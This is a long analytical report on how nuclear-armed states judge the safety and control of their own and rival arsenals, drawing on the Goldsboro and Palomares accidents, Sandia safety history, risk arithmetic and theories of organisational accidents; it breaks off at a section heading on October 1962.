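# How Nuclear States Judge the Safety of Their Own Arsenals and Those of Rivals

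## What makes a nuclear arsenal safe and how a government judges it

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Each government has to keep its own weapons from exploding by accident or falling into the wrong hands. Each also has to judge how well its rivals do the same, usually without being able to inspect their weapons. The two judgements have often differed greatly. In 1958 an officer told President Dwight Eisenhower that, with proper safety controls, the chance of an accidental detonation of a new type of bomb "approaches zero", according to a declassified briefing in *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), a collection from the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University. Four years later American officials were so worried about Soviet control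 of Soviet weapons that they described the locks on American weapons to Moscow.

That contrast rests on a state's beliefs that its own arsenal is under control and that a rival's may not be. Both can be true, since a careful state may have a careless rival. But when two rivals each hold both beliefs, they disagree about both arsenals, and one of them is wrong about each unless they differ only over how much risk is tolerable.

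In this report, nuclear safety means protection against accidental nuclear detonation, for example from a crash, a fire or an electrical fault. Nuclear security is protection against theft, sabotage or unauthorised use. Command and control means the people, procedures and equipment through which leaders order or prevent the use of nuclear weapons. Official usage varies. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Pentagon's handbook on nuclear weapons, also counts unauthorised acts under safety, and uses "surety" to cover safety, security and control together. The narrower terms are more useful for comparing arsenals because a weapon can be secure without being safe, as when a bomb with faulty wiring is kept in a well-guarded vault.

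### Fear of a rival's leaders and fear of a rival's weapons

Distrust of intentions is the fear that a rival's leaders will choose to attack, while distrust of control is the fear that the rival's weapons will be used by accident or without authority. Most nuclear governments have felt both at once, but either can exist without the other. A government certain that its rival's leaders wanted peace would still fear accidental or unauthorized use, and knowing that those leaders had perfect control of their weapons would not remove the fear of a deliberate attack.

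The economist Thomas Schelling was already distinguishing accidental war from deliberate war in 1960, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Meteors, Mischief, and War*. He remarked that the disaster in one novel about nuclear catastrophe perhaps came too easily, since the plot combined false alarms and misunderstandings with two large countries "premeditating war anyhow".

A government that fears a deliberate attack tends to build more weapons and hold them at higher readiness. If it fears an accident on the other side, it has reason to want the rival's weapons better locked and less ready, and it may even help with the locks. A launch ordered by leaders with full authority because their warning system misled them falls between these cases. The order is legitimate, but they would not have given it with correct information, so it is best counted as a failure of control.

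Public statements are weak evidence of what a government fears. A minister who says that a rival cannot look after its weapons may be arguing that the rival should not have them. Private papers, spending and offers of help are better evidence.

### Always and never

The basic requirement in the Pentagon handbook is that a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the president authorises it, and must never detonate anywhere else or for any other reason. Insiders call this the always/never rule. The political scientist Peter Feaver rightly called it a problem, because almost anything that makes a weapon less likely to explode by mistake adds something between the order and the explosion that can fail, or take too long, when the order is real.

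The US Navy's handling of its own weapons shows the trade-off between safety and military performance. William Stevens, a former safety official at Sandia, the American laboratory that engineers much of a warhead's non-nuclear machinery, described it in an internal history obtained by the National Security Archive (2022). He wrote that for decades the Navy wanted its shipboard weapons to have a removable part, which the local commander would hold until the decision to fire. For submarine missiles the same precaution was "intolerable" because it reduced readiness too much. In the 1980s, designers wanted the new warhead for the Trident submarine missile to use insensitive high explosive, which fire or impact is much less likely to set off. This explosive is heavier, so each missile would have had less range or fewer warheads. The National Security Archive's *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film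 Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety Effort* (2014) recounts that the Navy overruled the designers.

Command and control involves the same tension. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (NC3 is nuclear command, control and communications), describes a balance between positive control, which ensures that weapons will work when leaders want them, and negative control, which ensures that nobody can use them otherwise. If an enemy kills the leaders or cuts their communications, a force that leans towards negative control "fails safe" because its weapons stay unusable, while one that leans towards positive control "fails deadly" because the people holding the weapons can still fire them. Narang's main point is that every state gives its forces the ability to fire at some stage, but states differ in when they do it. A judgment that an arsenal is under control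 therefore applies only to a particular time, since weapons kept in locked storage in peacetime may be in the hands of junior officers a few days into a war.

Bruce Blair, a former launch officer and well-informed critic of American practice, thought that control of the most destructive American weapons leaned "much more strongly toward always" for much of the Cold War and since.

### The bomb and its safeguards

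A nuclear weapon has a core of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, known as the pit, surrounded by a shell of high explosive. When detonators fire the shell on all sides at once, it crushes the core and starts the nuclear explosion. Some early models used a capsule of nuclear material that crews usually carried apart from the weapon and inserted only for use. As the Department of Defense explained in its 1981 summary of accidents, the high explosive in a weapon without its capsule could go off without causing a nuclear detonation. Anybody could check this kind of safety by looking, and a Sandia history of the 1980s calls it visible and almost absolute.

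Sealed-pit weapons, which entered the American stockpile in the late 1950s, permanently contain their nuclear material, so they are ready for immediate use. But an accident that sets off the conventional explosive can scatter plutonium. Whether it also causes a nuclear explosion depends on the weapon's design and electrical system, which nobody can check by looking. Designers therefore adopted a standard called one-point safety, which requires that if the explosive detonates at a single point instead of all around, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT be no more than one in a million.

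Electrical safety matters just as much, because a stray current that reaches the detonators could set off the weapon without an order. In modern American warheads, a barrier surrounds the critical parts, and two switches called "stronglinks" control the path through it. Each stronglink operates only when it receives its own pattern of pulses, which lightning or a short circuit is very unlikely to imitate. One requires a signal of human intent, and the other requires evidence that the weapon is really in flight. Beside each stronglink, designers place a "weaklink" that a fire or blow will destroy first, leaving the weapon inoperable.

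An environmental sensing device is a part that must detect signs of flight before a weapon can arm. In a missile warhead, for instance, it may close a circuit only after sensing the acceleration of a launch, so that a warhead dropped from a crane will not arm. The armed services resisted the idea when Sandia's engineers offered it to them. The engineers called the devices "goofproofers", and Air Force officers told them bluntly that the service had no "goof off" personnel. The officers' reply shows that people can take a safety device as an accusation of carelessness.

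A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock that keeps a weapon from being armed without the right code. It protects against unauthorised use, whereas a sensing device protects mainly against accidents. Narang notes that experts have always regarded PALs as a way to delay unauthorised use, since somebody with enough time and skill may get round one. The two-person rule has a similar purpose and needs no electronics. At least two qualified people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

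### Readiness and warning

The danger an arsenal poses also depends on where its warheads are kept. Storing them apart from their missiles, rather than mated (already fitted to a missile or loaded on an aircraft), makes an accidental or rogue launch nearly impossible, but preparing to launch then takes hours or days and is visible in a crisis. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, estimate that about 9,745 warheads were available for military use in January 2026. Some 4,012 of them were deployed with missiles and aircraft, and the rest were in central storage. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. China has long kept most of its warheads apart from its launchers, though Kristensen and Korda think it may now have up to 34 with operational forces.

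The most extreme form of bomber readiness was airborne alert, which kept aircraft in the air with nuclear weapons on board. A surprise attack on the airfields could not destroy planes that were already flying. But armed bombers spent thousands of hours in flight, at risk of crashing, and the United States gave up the practice in 1968.

Radars and satellites can detect a missile attack before it lands. A government that launches its own missiles in that interval, so that they aren't destroyed in their silos, is following a policy of launch on warning. The interval is short, as documents in the National Security Archive (2019) show. The American radar system of the early 1960s gave about fifteen minutes' notice. According to a 1975 study, land-based Minuteman missiles would need about seven minutes after the president's decision to reach high altitude. NTI, an American organisation that works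 on nuclear risks, estimates that the president would have at most twelve minutes to decide.

False alarms, mistaken reports that an attack is under way, worry critics so much because a missile, unlike a bomber, cannot turn back. American officials never agreed on whether to launch missiles on warning of an attack. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told a senator in 1961 that fifteen minutes would be enough to assess the warning, consult the president and launch part of the force, yet by one account he later swore that the United States would never launch on warning while he held office. William Odom, a White House adviser, wrote in autumn 1979 that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that missiles were under attack. That same autumn NORAD, the American warning centre, mistakenly reported a Soviet attack.

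### What each side can see

In most respects, a government knows its own arsenal far better than its rival's. It knows the rules, the training and the design of the locks, but it may know much less about how often these have failed, because secrecy also keeps information from people inside the government. Carl Carlson, a young physicist at Sandia who seems to have drafted its 1959 survey of weapon safety, had to collect accident data from reluctant armed services, and he recommended that they report mishaps regularly. Stevens prepared a shortened version of his later history at the lowest level of restriction so that it would reach as many weapons specialists as possible, but the Department of Energy classified it as secret. A film that Sandia made about its own safety work called a 1966 crash in Spain the first on foreign soil, and its producer may not have known about a 1958 accident in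 Morocco.

Presidents and ministers depend on what reaches them through this system, so a president at a briefing may hold a different opinion from an engineer examining burnt circuit boards. Speaking of what "the Americans" or "the Soviets" believed is therefore misleading.

A rival's arsenal is even harder to judge. Narang calls command and control one of a state's most closely guarded secrets, since an enemy who knew how it worked could paralyse the whole force. Outsiders mostly infer it from the state's general strategy. States sometimes create uncertainty deliberately. A Reagan directive required American policy to leave Soviet planners unsure whether the United States would launch on warning. Soviet strategy remains largely undocumented. Rivals' arsenals are not becoming easier to judge, either. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports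 that the last treaty under which Washington and Moscow exchanged figures on their deployed forces expired in February 2026, and that Britain and France have both decided to stop publishing the size of their arsenals.

A government therefore knows its own safeguards in detail and its rival's hardly at all, and what it does learn about the rival, from intelligence reports or rumour, is likely to be about problems. Even without vanity, this could make it confident in its own arsenal and suspicious of its rival's. Neither side can correct the picture with numbers, because neither publishes failure rates. The American one-in-a-million figures are design requirements, not measured failure rates. Stevens thought the public should accept that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

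### When confidence goes too far

A government is overconfident about the safety of its arsenal if its belief is stronger than its evidence allows, even if no accident happens. So although no nuclear weapon is known to have detonated by accident, governments that trusted their safeguards may still have been overconfident.

A small number of accidents without a nuclear detonation can rule out only fairly high risks. If each of *n* accidents independently had the same probability *p* of causing a nuclear detonation, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *n* is 30 and *p* is one in ten, that chance is still about 4 per cent. Thirty accidents without a detonation therefore rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only risks above roughly one in ten per accident. To show from the record alone that the risk is no higher than one in a million, a government would need about three million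 accidents without a detonation.

Claims of tiny risk must therefore rest on engineering, and their accuracy depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. If they do, three safeguards that each fail in one crash in a hundred will all fail together in one crash in a million. If a single blow can defeat all three, they may all fail in as many as one crash in a hundred. A government that quotes the one-in-a-million figure without having tested for such a blow is overconfident, even if no accident ever happens.

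In the mid-1970s Sandia's reviewers found that they could not predict when some weapons might detonate in certain accidents, or even show by analysis how unsafe a given weapon was. Senior officials decided that, since no accidental detonation had occurred, it was acceptable to do more studies and improve the weapons gradually. The clean record did not show that the remaining risk was small. But the officials' position had some merit, because the record did rule out very high risks and replacing the whole stockpile would have been an enormous undertaking.

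Near misses are harder to interpret. Weiner (2023) observes that the usual accounts treat them as proof that deterrence fails "safe" thanks to cool heads and technical safeguards, when the outcome may have been coincidence. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied American nuclear accidents, called this "the catch 22 of close calls", a phrase also used in a paper from the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. The details of an episode usually help in judging it. It counts in the system's favour if a second sensor, installed for that purpose, catches a false alarm. It counts against the system if the alarm ended because one officer happened to doubt it, or if several safeguards failed before the last one held, even though disaster was avoided in all these cases. In a passage of *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which the blogger Milan reproduces in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma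 with nuclear weapons*, Sagan judged that the American forces did less well than people knew at the time but better than anyone should have expected.

Suspicion of a rival has to meet the same standard. It is justified when it rests on something specific that the suspicious government would also worry about at home, such as mated warheads without locks, weak guards, a faulty warning system or an army that may not obey its government. Such suspicion can be reasonable even after a decade without an accident. It is poorly founded when it rests on a low opinion of the other nation or on the rival's silence about its arsenal. Because the stakes are so high, ignorance justifies precautions, such as a hotline or an offer of technical help, but not the belief that the rival's weapons are out of control. Similarly, a lack of reported accidents at home does not justify the belief that none could happen.

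## American bombs, the Goldsboro crash and the claim of near-zero risk

In March 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, were planning how their forces would hold and exercise with sealed-pit weapons. They wrote that safety controls had reduced the risk of an inadvertent detonation to a "negligible factor", since four control mechanisms had to operate before a weapon could detonate. The same set of papers, published by the National Security Archive, required part of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers, to stay "fully armed and ready" at all times. The Chiefs could hardly have defended that requirement without the assurance that the weapons were safe.

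President Eisenhower and General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had made similarly optimistic remarks to the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan. Neither knew that a new type of weapon, the sealed-pit bomb, was entering the arsenal. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that built the weapons, soon pointed out that their remarks did not apply to it. He wrote that if a crash set off the high explosive in a sealed-pit bomb, the explosion would scatter plutonium and might force an evacuation and a clean-up.

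General Thomas Power, who commanded SAC, told the Air Force chief of staff in February 1959 that the possibility of an accidental detonation was "extremely remote". He trusted the controls in the cockpit and the rule that nobody handled a weapon alone. But he disliked some of the safety equipment, including the cords, called lanyards, that let the crew pull the safing pins out of the bombs from inside the aircraft. He wanted "a point of balance" between safety on one side and reliability and quick reaction on the other.

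Commanders had some reason to be wary of safety devices. In the internal history *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, Stevens (2001) recalls that one of the weapons laboratories designed the earliest mechanical safing device in a hurry. Tests of stockpiled weapons later showed that its sliding metal parts could stick and stop the weapon from working. The repair was costly, and the Navy "did not soon forgive the errors".

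### Doubts inside the programme

The Air Force's safety reviewers were less comfortable than its generals. In January 1958 their study group began including a standard paragraph, reproduced by Stevens, in its findings. The group warned that anyone who knew the circuits and had "a handful of equipment, a little time, and the intent" could set off a warhead at full yield, so guards were the main protection. The paragraph concerned sabotage, so it did not contradict the Joint Chiefs on accidents, but it shows that the hardware was easier to defeat than a phrase like "four separate control mechanisms" suggests.

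Carl Carlson's 1959 study for Sandia covered both accidents and misuse. He called safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages" and thought absolute safety was an illusion, since the services had to accept some risk if they wanted "useful" weapons. He warned that an accidental explosion might be mistaken for the start of a war. He estimated the risk of a spontaneous nuclear detonation, excluding human error, at one in a hundred million.

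That figure covered only a weapon that went off by itself, so it supports the Joint Chiefs only for a weapon sitting undisturbed. Carlson dealt separately with an "overzealous" officer and with "impulsive or psychotic actions". The estimate cannot have relied much on the accident record, because he had found little data on past accidents and, according to Stevens, no deep understanding of what had happened in them.

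He advised changing the electrical systems. The T-249, a control box found in almost every nuclear-armed aircraft, let a crew arm a bomb with two simple switching operations. Sandia designed a better one. The armed services at first declined to pay for it, but SAC bombers received the new box in 1958 and, a year later, a separate "War-Peace Switch", which a second crew member had to operate. By October 1961, when Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961) followed up Carlson's work, two hydrogen bombs had fallen on North Carolina. Sandia's engineers wrote in it that equipment malfunctions were "never assumed to be negligible".

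### Two bombs over North Carolina

At about half past midnight on 24 January 1961, a B-52 on airborne alert crashed near Goldsboro. During refuelling over the Atlantic, the tanker's crew had seen fuel leaking from the bomber's right wing, and the bomber lost 37,000 pounds of fuel in about two minutes. The pilot was practising a landing at around 10,000 feet, a normal precaution before the real one, when he lost control and the aircraft broke up. Five of the eight men aboard survived. The aircraft's two Mark 39 bombs, each with a yield of about four megatons, fell out.

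Sandia sent an engineer the same day. Bickelman (1961), in *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base*, recorded the state of the parts as the recovery teams dug them up. A Mark 39 was supposed to arm in steps. The crew pulled the safing pins by lanyard and used the T-249 to send a 28-volt signal to an arm/safe switch inside the bomb. As the bomb left the aircraft, rods pulled out of it and set off a small pulse generator, which fired a low-voltage battery. A parachute opened, switches sensitive to air pressure closed, and a timer ran long enough for the bomber to get away. A high-voltage battery then fired, and a crush switch in the nose sent the firing signal when the bomb hit the ground. If the arm/safe switch was still at "safe", the firing signal could not reach the detonators.

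| Step | Bomb that came down by parachute | Bomb that fell free |
|---|---|---|
| Safing pins and arming rods pulled out | Yes | Yes |
| Low-voltage battery fired | Yes | Yes |
| Parachute opened | Yes | No |
| Timer ran to the end | Yes | No, it stopped on impact after 12 to 15 seconds |
| High-voltage battery fired | Yes | No |
| Arm/safe switch closed | No, it stayed at "safe" | No, although its indicator showed "arm" |

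The aircraft's structure twisted as it came apart, and the strain on the lanyards pulled the pins without any action by the crew. The parachute bomb then behaved as it would have over a target. It landed upright with its nose about 18 inches into the mud, and only the arm/safe switch kept it from detonating.

The free-falling bomb hit the ground before its timer finished, so the high-voltage battery never fired. Its arm/safe switch had been at "safe" when the bomb left the aircraft. The impact turned the switch's indicator to "arm" but also wrecked the switch, and Bickelman concluded that the contacts had never closed. This bomb was much further from detonating than the other, even though its switch appeared to be in the more dangerous position.

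Later accounts disagree on several points. The disposal team at first assumed that the free-falling bomb's high explosive had gone off and made the crater. Bickelman rejected this because the team found the bomb's parts in the hole. A 1987 Sandia review by R. N. Brodie, quoted at length in Wellerstein's *The final switch* (2013), still says that the explosive detonated. It also says that the breakup pulled the pin from only one bomb. Bickelman's account is better evidence on both points because he examined the wreckage. Hancock's *Brush with Catastrophe* (2021) puts the buried bomb more than 180 feet down, but Bickelman reported its fission stage at about 20 feet. The diggers stopped at 50 feet without finding a part that contained uranium, and the Air Force bought the right to forbid digging there. The Archive's summary credits the T-249 with preventing the explosion. However, the switch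 that held was in the bomb, while the T-249 was in the navigator's compartment, which burned.

### How close it came

Bickelman concluded that the safety features of both bombs had behaved "in a normal manner" and that no hazard had resulted. J. M. de Montmollin and W. R. Hoagland, who wrote Sandia's longer analysis that February, agreed about what had stopped the bombs from detonating but were worried about the lanyards. They urged the Air Force to speed up Alt 197, a modification that would remove the lanyards.

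Eight years later Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, reviewed a popular account of the crash by the physicist Ralph Lapp and corrected its mistakes, including an exaggerated yield. KVPR's *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself* includes passages in which Jones concluded that only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe and that the Mark 39 was not safe enough for airborne alert. Jones counted three failures among the bomb's four safety mechanisms. Truthdig's *When the Eastern Seaboard Nearly Became a Fallout Zone*, drawing on the *Guardian*'s report of the memo, adds that he thought an electrical jolt could easily have shorted the last switch.

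Bickelman and Jones disagreed far more about what counted as a failure than about what had happened. The rods, the pressure switches and the timer all worked as designed, responding to a bomb leaving an aircraft and falling. They protect a bomb in storage or in its rack, but offer little protection when the aircraft breaks up, because the effect on the bomb is almost the same as a release. The Joint Chiefs had counted four separate mechanisms, but a single event defeated three of them. In a Sandia film that Wellerstein transcribes, an engineer remarks that some people could say the bomb "worked exactly like designed", while others could say that all but one switch operated.

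Hancock reports both that the parachute bomb completed five of six arming steps and that it completed six of seven. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said six of seven in 1983. The difference matters less than it seems to, because the total depends on how finely one divides the sequence. By any count, one barrier was left, the only one that still depended on a deliberate act by the crew.

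In the same film, Sandia's engineers mention some thirty incidents in which this kind of switch had operated inadvertently. They don't say how many switches were in service, so we can't calculate a failure rate. If, for example, one bomb in a thousand had its switch wrongly at "arm", the Goldsboro crash would have carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a four-megaton explosion. Wellerstein estimates that the fallout could have reached lethal levels over nearly a thousand square miles.

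In January 1963 McNamara told defence and State Department officials that crashes in North Carolina and Texas had avoided a nuclear explosion "by the slightest margin of chance, literally the failure of two wires to cross". This is an imprecise description of a switch in the "safe" position, though it fits Jones's worry about a short circuit. The Texas case was probably a B-47 that caught fire on take-off near Abilene in November 1958, when the bomb's high explosive detonated without a nuclear yield. McNamara also thought it unlikely that the Soviets were spending as much as the Americans to prevent an accidental launch, so he assumed that Soviet weapons were less safe even though he doubted the American ones.

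Sandia had already designed the modification that would have changed how the bombs responded. According to Stevens, the kits were ready but the Air Force had not yet installed them when the B-52 crashed. The Air Force then took its Mark 39s off deployed status until it had done the work. Stevens adds that, as far as he knew, nobody had the job of checking whether safety modifications reached the weapons on time. The Pentagon did not end the flights until seven years after Goldsboro, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Ghosts in the Machine* (2013).

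### A limit of one in a million

On 17 January 1966 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with its tanker above the Spanish village of Palomares, and seven of the eleven airmen died. The high explosive went off in two of the bombs according to *DoD nuclear mishaps*, Reese's compilation of official accident summaries, and in three according to the National Security Archive. The explosions spread plutonium over the area, a danger Strauss had warned of in 1958. American crews shipped about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation to the United States, and the Navy searched until April for a bomb that had fallen into the sea. Air Force press officers spoke of "the thing that is not a bomb" because the Spanish government wanted no mention of nuclear weapons.

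None of the bombs produced a nuclear yield. Reese credits devices such as cockpit switches and arming controls with preventing the weapons from arming at both Goldsboro and Palomares. That credit is fair, but the devices could not prevent a crash from releasing plutonium, because a bomb's high explosive can burn or detonate without being armed.

Palomares and the 1968 crash at Thule in Greenland led officials to reconsider how safe a weapon had to be. Earlier requirements typically limited the chance of a premature detonation to one in a million, without specifying a unit such as per weapon. Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's liaison committee with the AEC, saw that if the limit applied to each weapon, 10,000 weapons could together carry a risk of about one in a hundred, which no politician could accept. Carlson's figure of one in a hundred million is ambiguous in the same way. If he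 meant it per weapon, it implied a risk of one in 10,000 for an arsenal of 10,000 weapons.

Sandia's engineers told Walske that they had meant one in a million per accident. His letter of March 1968 therefore set two limits on the chance that a new warhead would detonate before launch. In normal storage and handling, it could be no more than one in a billion over the warhead's lifetime. In a crash, fire or other abnormal event, it could be no more than one in a million for each warhead exposed. For 10,000 weapons in normal conditions, the first limit comes to one in 100,000 over their lifetime, which Stevens considered "probably an acceptable level of risk".

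Brodie's review states the standard as an annual risk of no more than one in a million for an arsenal of 10,000 weapons or more. This agrees with Walske's limit for normal conditions if a weapon serves for about ten years, but with his limit for accidents only if about one weapon a year is involved in one. Reese describes accidents between 1958 and 1968 involving at least 24 weapons that contained nuclear material, or roughly two a year. At that rate, even bombs that met Walske's limit would have slightly exceeded the annual figure. The larger problem was that the limit applied to future designs, while the weapons on alert in 1968 predated it.

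### Four urgent weapons and the case for waiting

Within Sandia, the argument over old weapons had begun before Walske's letter. In 1965 Tom Brumleve, an engineer at its Livermore branch, circulated a memorandum called "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety". He pointed out that far more staff worked on whether weapons would detonate when intended than on whether they might detonate by accident. Don Cotter, a senior manager who had himself pushed for sensing switches in bombs, withdrew the memorandum and told him to back his views with specific cases. One copy was kept in a permanent file. Stevens thought that Brumleve had ignored Sandia's achievements and given its rivals material to use against it. Management still reviewed the subject in early 1968 and set up a weapon safety department.

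The department's work led to a 1974 letter from Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, urging the government to retire or modify seven types of air-delivered weapon. Sandia had put aircraft weapons first partly because their arm/safe switches so often operated by mistake, according to the letter, which is reproduced in Sandia's *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb*. Sandia staff also showed officials in Washington a board of components that they had burned and crushed. Cotter, who by then held Walske's old post at the Pentagon, was among the officials who took the display as an attack on their management of the stockpile and "reacted so angrily", Stevens wrote, "that their comments defied reason".

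After a review of the whole stockpile in the mid-1970s, senior officials settled for further study and gradual improvement because there had never been an accidental nuclear detonation. Sandia's experts considered this "laissez-faire" and listed weapons to retire or modify. Four needed urgent attention: the B28 and B53 bombs, the Nike-Hercules air-defence missile and the Genie, a nuclear rocket that fighters carried for use against bombers. The Defense Department accepted the recommendations in principle in 1979 and made changes, but in 1987 Brodie still listed the same four as a concern.

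Officials took even longer to act on the W69, the warhead of a short-range missile that B-52s carried on ground alert. During the 1980s, according to the National Security Archive, senior Pentagon and Energy Department officials sidestepped questions about its safety. Defense Secretary Richard Cheney did not ban the missile from alert bombers in peacetime until 1990, after a senator took an interest, Sandia's directors testified to Congress and the *Washington Post* ran the story.

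### What the clean record can prove

The case for waiting rested on the absence of a detonation, which can be used to estimate an upper limit on the yearly risk. The earlier arithmetic for accidents also works for years if *p* is the chance of an accidental detonation in any one year and does not change. At 95 per cent confidence, the upper limit on *p* satisfies *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit after *n* years without a detonation is about 3/*n*.

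Thirty clean years therefore rule out only yearly risks above about 10 per cent, and showing that the risk is below one in a million a year would take about three million clean years. The officials of the mid-1970s had about 17 years' experience with sealed-pit weapons, which rules out only yearly risks above about 16 per cent. If the true risk had been one in ten a year, they would still have had a one-in-six chance of a clean record. The record up to 2026 rules out yearly risks above about 4 per cent.

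Even these figures make the record look better than it is, because the risk has not stayed the same. Armed bombers flew on airborne alert for a decade at most, and ten years without an accidental nuclear explosion rule out only yearly risks above about 26 per cent. The years after 1968, when no bombers were flying on alert, provide almost no evidence of how dangerous the flights had been.

Counting accidents instead of years does not help much. The Pentagon's official list has 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980, and Reese's compilation includes the statement that the United States has never had even a partial nuclear detonation by accident. But in 14 of the 32, the nuclear material was absent or separate from the explosive, and two more involved only components. At most 16 accidents could therefore have tested the safeguards against a nuclear explosion, and one of those is still classified.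 Sixteen accidents without a detonation rule out only risks above about 17 per cent per accident.

The official summaries also leave out some of the danger. In December 1964, technicians at a Minuteman missile silo in South Dakota repeatedly removed and replaced a fuse, firing a small rocket that knocked the warhead 75 feet to the floor. Reese records that all safety devices operated properly. But Sandia warned in its own report, which the Archive published in 2022, that an improper recovery could have had "serious consequences" because static electricity might have reached the damaged warhead. An internal Pentagon list of accidents and incidents, DoD (2023), runs to 225 pages and includes much smaller mishaps, such as testers accidentally firing the detonator wires of an inert Mark 17 bomb.

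A count of detonations and crashes would not include the most prominent recent lapse. In 2007 the Air Force mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana, where they sat unguarded for hours. The episode led to a major shake-up of the service's leadership. Nothing suggests that the warheads were close to exploding, but the Air Force had lost track of them and so left them without the guards on whom much of nuclear security depends.

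### Can engineering fill the gap?

Defenders of low estimates can reply that the one-in-a-million figure comes from engineering analysis, not from the clean record. Engineers heat, crush and electrify components, find out how each one fails, and combine the results. Accidents also supply evidence, even when nothing detonates. The Goldsboro crash showed which parts of a Mark 39 would operate when a bomber broke up. Donnell (2011), writing from Sandia in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, attributes the laboratory's main design lessons to accidents, incidents and tests. The reply is sound in principle, since no hazardous industry could wait three million years for its data.

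A more surprising defence comes from *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, by the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns for disarmament in New Mexico. It puts the risk of death in a nuclear weapons accident at very roughly a millionth of the risk from other accidental causes. The group suspects that the drive for ever safer warheads mostly protects jobs and budgets at the laboratories. But the risk comparison depends on the yearly chance of an accidental explosion, which is the number in dispute. Accidents of all kinds kill something like 100,000 Americans a year, and a millionth of that is a tenth of a death. If an accidental explosion would kill 100,000 people, the group's figure is right only if the yearly chance of one is about one in a million.

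Whether engineering supports such a number depends on the weapon, and for the older types it did not. By the mid-1970s Sandia had studied abnormal accidents for several years and still could not show by analysis how unsafe some weapons were. For those weapons, officials had only the clean record to rely on, and at that point it could not rule out a risk of one in ten a year. The officials who chose to wait may well have been right that the danger was small, but they had no way of knowing it.

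The case for near-zero risk is much stronger for weapons with stronglinks and weaklinks, which Sandia designed to fail safely in the kinds of accident that had overcome earlier safeguards. But the estimate holds only if the armed forces use the safeguards. The B61-5 was the first bomb with the new hardware, and the Air Force put it on alert in Europe under F-4 fighters that were too old to send one stronglink its special signal in flight. Stevens wanted the loading crew to give the signal as late as possible. The Air Force instead bypassed that stronglink when it loaded the bombs, so they stood on peacetime alert without one of their two main protections against an accidental nuclear explosion.

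## The Cuban missile crisis, the Thule crash and two theories of accidents

The stronglink that the Air Force bypassed on the B61-5 had no fault. Engineers can estimate how often a switch fails, but how people treat it depends on the organisation they work in. Social scientists have argued since the 1980s over how much safety organisations can achieve.

### Two theories of accidents

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, set out normal accident theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. He thought technologies were dangerous when they combined interactive complexity with tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see at the time. Two supposedly independent pumps may share a power cable, for example. In a tightly coupled system,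 one step follows another too quickly for anyone to stop or try something else. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so there is time to correct most mistakes, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple. Perrow put nuclear plants and nuclear weapons among the systems that have both properties. In such systems, he argued, small faults will sometimes combine unexpectedly and spread before anybody understands them. He called these accidents normal because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

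Perrow doubted that better management could eliminate accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems. Complexity requires people on the spot to be free to improvise, but tight coupling requires strict central rules, and an organisation cannot fully have both.

High reliability theory is more hopeful. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that it began in the mid-1980s at the University of California, Berkeley. She, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin studied organisations that did hazardous work with surprisingly few disasters, such as aircraft carrier crews. Researchers in their school attribute this record to four things: leaders who put safety first and pay for it, redundancy (backing up one part or person with another), authority for the people nearest the danger within a strong shared culture, and learning by trial and error. *High reliability organizations* (2019), a blog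 post on the debate, adds constant training and simulating failures.

The two theories lead to different expectations about nuclear forces.

| | High reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Commanders who dread an accidental war will pay for safety | Safety competes with readiness, budgets and careers |
| Redundancy | A second sensor or officer catches the first one's error | Extra parts interact in hidden ways, and people rely on someone else to check |
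| Authority | Well-trained crews handle surprises correctly | Crews tied to orders cannot adapt, and crews free to adapt may bypass safeguards |
| Learning | Near misses lead to repairs | Units excuse, hide or reinterpret their near misses |

Scott Sagan tested these expectations in *The Limits of Safety*. He argued that American nuclear forces were the most favourable case for high reliability theory. Their leaders feared an accident more than almost anything, Congress funded them generously, their warning systems overlapped, and military discipline governed people's lives on and off duty. If dangerous failures were common even there, the optimistic theory would be in doubt. There had been no accidental wars to count, so he searched once-secret archives for close calls. For each one, he asked what had ended the danger and what the organisation had learned.

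### October 1962

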